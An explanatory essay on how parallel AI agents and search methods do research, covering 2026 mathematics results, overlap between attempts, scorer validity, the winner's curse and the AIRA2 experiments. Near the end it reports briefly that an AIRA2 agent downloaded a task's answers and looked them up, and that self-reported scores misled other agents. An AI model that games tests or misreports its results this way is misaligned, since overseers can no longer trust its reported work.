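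With $20 of search, at least one of the three methods beat the pre-AlphaEvolve record on five of the nine problems, but all three fell short on the other four. They were far below the record for the kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Gideoni and colleagues note that language models often try to build an answer to this problem from scratch instead of extending a known construction.

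Other developers still see value in more elaborate search. In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) gave their system the same model and budget as two other open-source systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, and got the best result on six of nine problems. They found that no single component explained this and that the components had to work together. Only some of their problems also appear in the simple-baselines study, so both results may hold. Their system matched or beat AlphaEvolve on only five of the nine problems and did substantially worse on the autocorrelation inequalities.

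### Who decides what to search

Gideoni and colleagues argue that the setup around a search, including the prompt, matters more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known score and suggests using circles of different sizes, placing some at the corners and edges, and trying specific optimization routines. ShinkaEvolve reached its record score in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a bare description of the problem.

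Six runs are too few to prove much. If the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded, all three runs with hints would be among the successes one time in five. If the effect is real, ShinkaEvolve's 150-sample result partly reflects what people put in the prompt. The same hints slightly lowered the scores of the two simple methods, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct that system's usual mistakes. A different kind of help worked better in an earlier version of the study, where plain sampling found the record packing within 1,000 samples when it was given code that computes the best radii for any set of centers.

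The other part of the setup is the formulation, which determines which solutions the search can test. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each is nonnegative beyond some distance from zero. The two distances can't both be very small, and the problem is to find how small their product can be. Any valid function gives an upper limit on the answer.

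Mathematicians had reached a limit of 0.3523 by building functions from the first four terms of a series of polynomials. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods kept that formulation and lowered the limit to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled the polynomials to reduce numerical errors. With this new formulation and the same $20 budget, every method they ran reached 0.3482, a further drop about 20 times as large as the one from searching within the old formulation.

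This is only one problem, and allowing more terms took no great insight. On three other problems, the researchers only tightened the limits on what the search could consider and confirmed that every method did worse. Search was also still needed to find the eight coefficients. But if the best four-term function gives 0.3521, as the agreement between methods suggests, no amount of extra sampling with four terms could have reached 0.3482. Judgement about the formulation determined the best result possible, and breadth helped the search reach it.

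A system could in principle rewrite the problem, but someone would need to check that solving each new version would still answer the original question. A system that can change the scorer can make the problem easier without making progress, so developers have a good reason to keep the formulation fixed.

### How the mathematics results of 2026 were found

Many of the biggest results of 2026 came from a different approach, in which a reasoning model receives an open problem in words and writes a proof. The model chooses its own formulation, and a proof checker or a mathematician evaluates the proof. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) traces the shift from AlphaEvolve to OpenAI's reasoning models, which have resolved many of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open.

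In May, what OpenAI describes as a new general-purpose reasoning model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found better ones. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood, who thinks this belief probably held people back. She says the experts who later studied the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. The model found one even though its training on the mathematical literature might easily have given it the same mistaken belief.

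OpenAI followed in the summer with ten more results from a model called Astra. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that each cost under $2,000, but notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success, so the hit rate can't be calculated. Once the results were public, people found that existing models could prove some of them too. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, concludes that often the only barrier had been asking the right question. However, it is easier to decide to ask a model about a problem after someone has shown that the problem is solvable.

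OpenAI used very large-scale parallel search on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down. The problem had been open for roughly 90 years when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof in September that they can. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, according to OpenAI's account in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

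noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* describes how OpenAI assigned some groups of agents to prove that the motion stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. OpenAI also included easier questions, and about 100 agents solved one of these, on the related Euler equations, in 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution as a starting point, and passed useful ideas between groups. With many agents pursuing both possible answers, nobody had to guess which was right, but the later stages depended on recognizing that the Euler result was useful.

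OpenAI also had outside information when it chose the problem. It says it began after hearing rumors that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list that includes Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem for almost a year with a colleague at Anthropic. He says OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about their work had reached the company. AlphaEvolve's Nikodym experiment suggests that just knowing a solution exists can help a lot, although nobody has measured how much it helped here.

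OpenAI's October release looks quite different. The company gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9 percent of them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That figure doesn't show how much of the computation ran in parallel, or how much the failures used.

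For most of these papers, the search was broad in the number of problems tried, and each solution came mainly from one agent's reasoning. Because OpenAI tried thousands of problems, it didn't need much judgement about which ones its model could solve. It could do this because mathematicians had already written down thousands of precise questions, most with a clear standard for an answer, and few other fields have such a list.

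OpenAI has used parallel agents partly to catch mistakes. The prompt it released for a proof of another 50-year-old conjecture told the model to delegate work to as many as 64 agents. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* notes that having many AIs work together and communicate is a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references, so some of those agents may have contributed more checking than new ideas.

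OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 is among the least documented results in this respect. The exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size, and many researchers had expected it to be 2. OpenAI published a method that achieves 9/4 in October and a proof that no method can do better in November. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the argument and how people and software have checked it, but doesn't report how many agents worked on it, how long they took or how many attempts failed. OpenAI's statement about single prompts covers most of the October papers but may not cover this one, so the result isn't yet evidence for either parallel search or long reasoning.

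## What each extra parallel agent adds and costs

Running 64 agents on one problem, as OpenAI has done, probably won't bring 64 times the benefit of running one. Copies of a model tend to produce the same ideas, so many of their attempts repeat one another. Each agent also needs machine time to test its ideas, and some experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished, however many agents are free.

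### How overlap shrinks the gain

Overlap (r) is the correlation in quality between parallel attempts. It arises when the attempts have something in common, such as a mistaken assumption from the same model. Suppose the quality of each attempt is the sum of a part shared by all attempts and a part that varies independently. If the shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variance in quality (σ²), the correlation between any two attempts is r.

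Keeping the best of N attempts only selects for a good separate part, because the shared part is the same in all of them. The separate part has variance (1 − r)σ<sup>2</sup>, so its standard deviation is σ√(1 − r). If quality is normally distributed, the best attempt therefore beats the average by

√(1 − r) × the gain from N independent attempts

An overlap of 0.75 halves the gain, since √0.25 is 0.5.

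| Overlap r | Best of 100 attempts (standard deviations above average) | Independent attempts that would do about as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2.17 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 3 |

Adding attempts is a very inefficient way to make up for overlap between them. At an overlap of 0.75, 10,000 attempts do only as well as about 23 independent ones, and matching 100 independent attempts takes about two million. A laboratory with this much overlap would do better to change what its agents share, for example by using a different model or questioning an assumption they all make.

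### How alike AI ideas are

Measuring r directly would require carrying out many ideas and scoring the results. Measuring how similar the ideas are as texts is much easier. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, did this for 219,655 AI-generated ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. Using five language models and five ways of organizing the agents, they gave agents five related papers at a time and asked for a new research idea.

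Software then converted each idea into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. Tang and Yang measured breadth as the average distance between two ideas in the same research area. This distance was 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for the same number of human papers. The average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, so mixing models added only a little breadth. The AI ideas were more concentrated than the human papers in every one of the 12 fields except mathematics.

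The AI ideas also stayed closer to the papers they started from. Their average distance from those papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the starting papers. One group of agents was told to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before", and its ideas had an average distance of 0.382, almost as far as the human work. Yet that group had the lowest breadth of the five, at 0.541. Asking for novelty seems to have moved the ideas further from the starting papers, but in similar directions.

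A 7.5 percent gap in breadth is not large, and it is weak evidence about r, because ideas on different subjects can fail for the same reason and ideas that read almost alike can differ greatly in quality. Comparing distances is also a bit unfair to the agents, since a human paper may cite one of the five starting papers in passing while studying something else. Four of the five models were fairly small. The strongest, GPT-5.4, had the lowest breadth (0.518, against 0.585 for the matching human papers), so these results show no sign that better models have more varied ideas.

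Telling agents where to look can make their ideas more varied, but not necessarily better. *IdeaTaste*, by Zhong and colleagues, found that AI proposals matched few of the ideas in 2026 papers, and also measured how often the proposals repeated one another. For one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, working on automated research, idea diversity was 23 percent when the agents chose freely. It rose to 74 percent when the researchers assigned topics and let agents read earlier agents' proposals, compared with 88 percent for human papers. But the share of human ideas that the proposals matched rose only from 1.7 to 1.8 percent, while the human papers matched 10.5 percent of one another's ideas.

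The proposals were much more likely to share a human paper's problem than its solution. Some large models, for instance, consist of many specialist sub-networks, and loading the right ones takes time. One human team retrained the part that chooses among them to reuse those already loaded. An AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and added software to predict which sub-networks it would need. Assigning topics can't fix this, because the agents differ from the researchers in what they do once they have a topic.

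The economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, that copies of a model would have highly correlated biases even if each were as smart as Einstein. A hundred Einsteins, he argues, might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He expects developers to reduce this correlation eventually, since they can alter an artificial network far more easily than a brain, and thinks teams of AI agents could end up more varied than human teams.

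### When agents follow one another

Agents that see one another's work can avoid repeating it, but they may also all follow the same lead. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents that shared a preprint server and chat rooms. The agents wrote 936 studies, most on small language models. In controlled trials, showing agents one another's scores made them follow an early leader instead of exploring. Maier gives no figures for these trials, so the size of the effect is unclear.

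The agents also introduced few new concepts. Their most popular subject was continual learning, which means training a model on new material without it forgetting the old. Twenty percent of their 125 main studies on it introduced a new method, measure, phenomenon or problem, compared with 90 percent of 166 human papers from leading conferences. This comparison favors the humans because conferences select for novelty, and nobody had selected the agents' studies. In a separate comparison with 202 human preprints, which hadn't passed a conference's review, AI judges rated the human work only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale.

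In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) measured crowding in a simpler setting. Chupilkin asked 1,000 agents, all running the same OpenAI model, which of 114 economics papers they would read in full, based on the titles and abstracts. Half of the agents could see how many earlier agents in their group had picked each paper. The groups with this information picked 73 different papers in total, compared with 90 for the groups without it.

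A second experiment gave randomly chosen papers a head start of five selections. Agents later picked these papers 60 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the others. The head start had nothing to do with quality, so following the crowd was a mistake. A test score, by contrast, usually carries some information about an idea. Agents that gather around a high-scoring method may be right to build on it, but they may also be neglecting better ones.

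### Eight workers on one problem

A Meta experiment shows how much there is to gain from building on earlier results. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested a research agent on 30 past Kaggle competitions, in which people competed to write the most accurate prediction program. The agent's score was the percentage of entrants it would have beaten.

AIRA2 uses evolutionary search with a store of solutions shared by all workers, each of which is an agent with its own chip. When a worker is free, it receives one solution to improve, or occasionally two to combine. For comparison, the researchers also ran eight workers that wrote every solution from scratch, and kept the best one.

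| Hours of running | One worker, building on stored solutions | Eight workers, starting from scratch | Four workers, sharing solutions | Eight workers, sharing solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41.3 | 54.7 | 56.9 | 59.9 |
| 24 | 56.8 | 64.0 | 71.2 | 71.8 |
| 72 | 63.5 | 65.2 | 76.5 | 76.0 |

The eight workers that started from scratch were ahead of the single worker early on, but after 72 hours they had almost the same score despite using eight times as much machine time. Eight workers that shared solutions scored about 11 points higher. Each score has a standard error of around 3.5 points, so the small differences in the table mean little.

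This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of sharing between workers. The workers that started from scratch also couldn't build on their own earlier solutions, whereas the single worker could. A fairer test would run eight separate searches, each improving its own solutions, and keep the best result. That would probably beat a single search, but these data don't show by how much.

On these tasks, doubling the number of workers from four to eight made no clear difference after the first few hours. Switching from Gemini 3.0 to the stronger Gemini 3.1 helped more, because it produced better proposals and code. With eight workers, the switch raised the score after 24 hours from 71.8 to 81.5.

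Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to their results for one, two, four and eight workers:

P = 100g / (g + 1), where g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1)

P is the score, N is the number of workers and t is the number of hours they run. The fitted values are α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854, with logarithms to base 10. For one worker running for 72 hours, the first logarithm is log 190.4, or 2.28, and the second is log 5.854, or 0.767. Multiplying the two logarithms and α together gives g = 1.70, so P is 170/2.70, or about 63, close to the measured 63.5.

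If every worker runs for 72 hours, the formula gives a score of 63 for one worker, 70 for two, 74 for four and 78 for eight. Each doubling raises the score by less than the one before, although it adds twice as many workers. The formula gives 81 for sixteen workers, but the researchers didn't test that many.

The formula also shows how best to divide a fixed amount of machine time among workers. With 72 hours of chip time, one worker running for 72 hours scores 63, eight workers running for nine hours score about 68, and 72 workers running for one hour would score only 58. The best number of workers grows with the square root of the total machine time, so a lab that doubles its machine time should use about 1.4 times as many workers and run them about 1.4 times as long.

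Applying this elsewhere would be risky. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say the advantage of more workers is specific to their kind of system. They also chose a formula in which the score always approaches 100 as the number of workers grows, so it can't show whether the score would level off below 100 however many workers were added.

AIRA2's gains depended even more on how the system scored solutions. The researchers set aside 20 percent of the training data and hid its labels from the agents. Scores on half of this data guided the search, and scores on the other half determined which solution was submitted at the end. In another version, agents divided the data themselves and reported their own scores, as in some earlier systems. With eight workers, this version scored 56.8 after 24 hours, the same as one worker with hidden scoring. After 72 hours, its score was slightly lower, at 56.3.

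The agents' own scores were inconsistent and sometimes wrong. A lucky split of the data or a bug could make a poor solution look excellent, and other agents then built on it. Earlier researchers had blamed such stagnation on overfitting, in which a solution fits the particular examples used for scoring rather than the underlying problem, but that doesn't seem to be the main cause here. With hidden scoring, it made little difference whether the final solution was chosen using the data that had guided the search or the untouched half.

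More workers also produce more results to check. AIRA2 beat the published record on 11 of 20 other machine-learning tasks, but when the researchers read the code, they found problems with five of the 11. On one task, the agent had downloaded the answers and looked them up.

### Why parallel machines can't replace a longer run

Suppose a researcher is looking for the best value of one setting, and each experiment shows whether the best value is higher or lower than the one she tried. If she runs ten experiments one after another and always tries the middle of the remaining range, she narrows the range to 1/1,024 of its original width. If she runs all ten at once, she has to choose the values in advance and can narrow the range to 1/11 at best. She would need 1,023 simultaneous experiments to match ten in a row.

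If the experiments can't inform one another, as with independent draws in best-of-N, their order doesn't matter, and a researcher could finish sooner by running them all at once. Most research falls between this extreme and the opposite one, where each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

This is why the taste multiplier in *TasteVal* counts hours on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 24 human experts and 20 models. They compare two runs by measuring how long the stronger one took to reach the weaker one's final score.

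The best model's multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean it could have matched the experts over the same period with less than half the chips, or that a less skilled researcher could catch up by renting 2.3 times as many.

On average, the best model's attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts', so a laboratory could afford many. But 30 separate attempts would use up to 1,200 hours of chip time, and unless they shared results, each would still have only 40 hours to learn from its own experiments.

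In AIRA2, eight workers running for three hours did at least as well as one running for 24. This is compatible with the previous result, despite the apparent conflict, because in three hours a worker can still run many small experiments, fix its errors and build on the others' solutions. The search therefore keeps many of its rounds of learning. The formula's prediction for 72 workers running for one hour shows what would happen if the search lost most of those rounds. The length of individual experiments also limits how much a search can be shortened, since AIRA2 allowed a single run of a program to last up to nine hours.

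In *AIM*, Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) built a system with a fixed total number of attempts, in which a language model decides before each round how many to run at once. Larger rounds cover more ideas, while smaller ones let the system learn from results more often. AIM beat the best earlier system by 1.6 points on one group of tasks and 4.9 on another, and matched that system's best score up to 3.1 times faster. It also had new ways of grouping ideas, choosing among them and checking the code, so the scores don't show how much varying the number of parallel attempts helped. In their theoretical analysis, Choi and colleagues found that covering more ideas helps most when many directions look plausible but few are good.

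Much research has steps that no number of workers can skip. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. Engineers have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over, and hiring more engineers won't get this done in ten minutes. Better tools might, such as a simulator accurate enough to test many changes to the production line at once. He suggests measuring the limit by giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed period, to see when the added agents mostly repeat work. The AIRA2 results come close to such a test, though only for up to eight workers.

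### When computing power is the limit

In AIRA2, every additional worker came with its own chip. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can easily add agents, but they have to share the chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the argument against relying on more researchers in this situation, and then replies to it. The argument is that machine learning researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, so once they are using their chips well, more agents writing experiments won't produce more results. And as the easy discoveries run out, each new one takes more experiments.

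Economists describe this kind of limit with a formula for two inputs that can only partly replace each other. Let K be computing power, L research labor and Y the pace of progress, all set to 1 at today's level. If the two inputs matter equally,

Y = (½K<sup>s</sup> + ½L<sup>s</sup>)<sup>1/s</sup>

where s measures how easily one input replaces the other. If s is negative and K stays at 1, then L<sup>s</sup> shrinks toward zero as labor grows, and Y can never exceed 2<sup>−1/s</sup>. Epoch AI, making the case for a tight limit, pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to s of about −0.4. With that value, a hundred times as much research labor makes progress only 3.9 times as fast, and unlimited labor only 5.7 times.

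Forethought replies that factories are a poor guide to AI research. The manufacturing estimates come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, so applying them to a hundredfold increase goes far beyond the data. AI researchers can also often learn from small models, whereas a washing-machine manufacturer can't learn much by making tiny washing machines. And more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed. Forethought thinks s is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would put the ceiling at 32 times today's pace or higher. That range is a judgement, and Epoch said it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

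More relevant to taste is Forethought's reply that the economic estimates are about adding workers, not about having better ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. That is only a small group's guess, but it is a larger speedup than unlimited labor could achieve in the formula with s at −0.4.

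*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. They considered what would happen if 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee. This would provide 900 times as much labor, but they expected progress to speed up only 2 to 20 times, mainly because experiments would still take time to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for machines. The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents could do much research, and the researchers stressed how uncertain they were.

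With a backlog like that, adding agents makes research taste more valuable instead of replacing it, because someone or something must choose which ideas to test. If a laboratory's chips can run 100 experiments a week, ten agents with ten ideas each can test them all. A thousand such agents have to discard 99 percent of their ideas untested. Extra agents can still help by finding bugs before a run, stopping hopeless runs early and getting more information out of each result.

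Smaller experiments are the main way around the limit. The interviewed researchers said that small experiments are usually limited by the time needed to write the code, and agents have greatly reduced that time. But one of them warned that some methods fail in small models and work in large ones. Training on human feedback, for example, works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory testing thousands of ideas on models that small could have rejected one of the most useful methods in the field.

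## Picking the best result when scores are noisy

A laboratory that tests thousands of ideas on small models gets an imperfect score for each one and keeps the idea that scores highest. The earlier best-of-N calculations assumed that this idea is also the best. Because of scoring errors, testing more ideas helps less than those calculations suggest, and it can even lead the laboratory to pick a worse idea.

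### How scorer validity limits the gain

Scorer validity (ρ) is the correlation between candidates' scores and their true values. If ρ is 1, the top-scoring candidate is always the best one, and if it is 0, choosing by score is no better than choosing at random.

Suppose that scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution, and that quality has a standard deviation of σ. A candidate that scores z standard deviations above average then has an expected quality of ρσz above average. With ρ at 0.5, for example, a score two standard deviations above average suggests a quality only one standard deviation above average. Among N independent candidates, the top score is on average m<sub>N</sub> standard deviations above the mean, where m<sub>N</sub> is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The true quality of the top-scoring candidate therefore beats the average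 by

ρ × σ × m<sub>N</sub>

| Attempts | m<sub>N</sub> (perfect scorer) | Gain with ρ = 0.9 | Gain with ρ = 0.7 | Gain with ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 1.08 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.76 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.27 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 2.70 | 1.54 |

Picking the best of ten candidates with a scorer whose validity (ρ) is 0.9 gives a gain of 1.39 standard deviations of true quality, compared with 1.30 for picking the best of a thousand with a validity of 0.4. The gain is proportional to validity but grows slowly with the number of candidates. Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the gain for any number of candidates, whereas a laboratory that already tries 100 would need to try about two million to double its gain without a better scorer.

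If taste makes a researcher's ideas one standard deviation better on average than a colleague's, she keeps that whole advantage however poor the scorer is. With ρ at 0.4, her top-scoring idea out of ten is 1.62 standard deviations above his average, while his top-scoring idea out of 10,000 is only 1.54 above it.

### The winner's curse

Noise also tends to make the winner's score overstate its quality, because a candidate usually comes first partly by being good and partly by getting a favorable error. This is called the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

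Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in business decisions. An executive who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. It falls to 0.54 if the options' true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 if they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction traced to an error in their simulation.

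Their remedy is to combine each estimate with what the searcher knew beforehand. If each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normal, this means moving the score toward the average:

corrected estimate = average + ρ² × (score − average)

Here ρ² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality.

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a good test case with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, its exact count. Each of the other nine labels is the true count plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, which can be negative. These nine labels are 36, 37, 44, 45, 52, 53, 54, 56 and 60.

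The box with exactly 50 coins is a better choice than the box with the highest label, 60. The nine labels have a variance of 71.5, and the dice alone would produce 66.5, so only about 7 percent of the variation seems to come from the boxes. The labels average 48.6, and 60 is 11.4 above that, so the corrected estimate for the top box is 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4, or 49.4. All nine labelled boxes actually held 45 coins.

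The correction changed the choice because some labels were more reliable than others. When all the scores are equally noisy, it lowers every high estimate without changing the ranking, so the searcher picks the same winner but forecasts its performance more accurately. The correction also requires a reasonable idea of how large the errors are.

### When more candidates make the result worse

The selection formula assumes normal errors, which makes very large errors extremely rare, but bugs can make them much more common. Suppose a scorer is perfect except for a bug that gives one run in 1,000 an unbeatable score, whatever its quality. With 10 attempts, the winner beats the average by 1.52 standard deviations, and with 100 by 2.27. The gain falls to 1.19 with 1,000 attempts, because there is a 63 percent chance that at least one run has the bug, and to almost zero with 10,000.

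*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result for candidates that score above some threshold, assuming that errors are independent of quality. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, the average quality of these candidates falls back to that of a random candidate as the threshold rises, because an extreme score is then much more likely to come from an extreme error than from extreme quality. If the errors are normally distributed and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising with the threshold.

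They also simulated best-of-N with up to 65,536 candidates. In most simulations, the errors had half the standard deviation of true quality, which corresponds to a scorer validity of about 0.89. More candidates always helped when the errors were normal. When both errors and quality had heavy tails, the winner's quality usually peaked at around 100 to 1,000 candidates and then declined. A scorer can evidently be accurate for ordinary candidates and still fail among the top-scoring ones, on which a large search depends.

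It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score chatbot replies and found no clear sign of heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that best-of-N avoids the most severe form of the problem when tails are only moderately heavy. The simulations that went wrong had heavier tails than that result covers.

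### Imperfect checkers

Many AI systems use a checker that only accepts or rejects, such as a set of software tests. Suppose a fraction p of a model's answers are correct and the checker accepts all of those, along with a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

The share of accepted answers that are correct doesn't depend on how many attempts the model makes. If 10 percent of its answers are correct, and the checker accepts all of those and 10 percent of the wrong ones, only 53 percent of accepted answers are correct. If the checker accepts 1 percent of the wrong ones instead, 92 percent are correct. Proof checkers accept almost no false proofs, which is one reason large searches work so well in mathematics.

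Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on simple programming tasks. They let models try repeatedly until a program passed the standard tests, then checked it with a much more thorough set. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, even with unlimited attempts. When they counted the harm from a faulty program that passed as four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that analysis. The models solved the easy tasks quickly, so further attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

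Better models still need good tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that the standard tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but the ones it writes are harder to catch. A laboratory that upgrades its model therefore has to remeasure its checker's error rates.

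Iyengar also reports that a small Llama model, given enough attempts at a set of competition math problems, produced at least one correct answer to 98 percent of them, but choosing the most common answer was right for only 43 percent. With real scorers, most of the benefit of extra attempts comes early. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, examined 185 sets of scored answers and found that accuracy typically came within about three percentage points of its best after ten attempts.

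### Winners chosen on too few measurements

Gideoni and colleagues found that their plain sampling method often matched evolutionary search on mathematical problems. They also tested automated searches for agent designs. Each design was a program that called a small language model several times to answer questions from a high-school math competition. The searches tried about 50 to 90 designs, ran each on the questions three times, and kept the one with the highest accuracy.

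On the following year's questions, all the winning designs did worse than a majority vote, which asks the same model each question several times and takes the most common answer. The winners' accuracy fell by more than 10 percent, compared with about 5 percent for the majority vote, so harder questions explain only part of the drop. When Gideoni and colleagues ran the winners ten times on the original questions, accuracy was also lower than first reported, and the apparent differences between the search methods mostly disappeared.

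In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better on a fixed set of questions. When that set had 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

The noise can look like progress when there is none. When one model started from instructions that already worked well, the loops with 16 questions showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks. On the unused questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and didn't change on the other.

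### What better selection costs

A searcher can use measurements to test more candidates or to test each candidate more carefully. If a single measurement has a validity of 0.4 and errors are independent, averaging ten measurements of the same candidate raises the validity to 0.81.

| Plan | Total measurements | Winner's true quality (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates, once each | 1,000 | 1.3 |
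| 100 candidates, ten times each | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 candidates once, then the top 100 ten more times | 2,000 | About 2.5 |
| 1,000 candidates, eleven times each | 11,000 | 2.7 |

Staged screening uses a quick measurement to decide which candidates to measure carefully. In this example, it gets most of the benefit of measuring everything eleven times with less than a fifth of the measurement effort. But the best of the 1,000 candidates has only about an even chance of reaching the second stage. The table also leaves out the effort of producing candidates, so it understates the total effort the broad plans require.

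Gideoni and colleagues recommend this approach for agent designs, where scoring a single design typically costs $1 to $10. They estimate that remeasuring only the top fifth costs half as much as measuring every design carefully. They combined this approach with a better way of comparing noisy results, and the resulting design was about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

Repeating a judgement only averages out errors that vary from one judgement to the next. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight AI judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to one set of math problems. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of one changed the success rate by at most 0.3 points. On a set of hard science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same change added 4.8 points when the model had 64 attempts.

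Retesting the winner on new questions corrects its reported score, because it wasn't chosen for its luck on those questions. Hu and Tang tested the first and last instructions of each loop on 64 new questions. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 questions had already used. The retest removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as many real gains, and detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

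The new questions also stop being fresh if the searcher uses the results to choose again. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) handle this in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* by setting aside a pool of questions that the search never uses. They repeatedly split the pool in two, use one part to choose among the finalists and the other to measure the choice, and average the results. Precise measurement can require many answers. Sarkar and Baichoo calculate that a standard design needs 192,000 answers to measure accuracy on 100 questions to within about three points at every number of attempts from 1 to 64. Their more efficient design needed 79,133.

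Scoring candidates more carefully doesn't always produce a better winner. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, an evolutionary search for better prompts, with either 16 or 256 questions for scoring, and kept the total number of scored answers the same. The small set left room to try 91 programs instead of 9, and the real gains were about the same (18.5 and 19.0 points on one task). The small set's noisy scores greatly exaggerated the improvement, but trying more programs seems to have made up for their effect on selection. In Hu and Tang's own loops, using 256 questions instead of 16 took 16 times as many evaluations and raised the real gains on that task but not on school math problems.

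### Whether designing a scorer takes taste

If exploring many ideas in parallel depends so heavily on the scorer, researchers may still need taste, but for designing scorers instead of choosing ideas. Even then, a laboratory would need much less judgement, because one good scorer can rank thousands of candidates.

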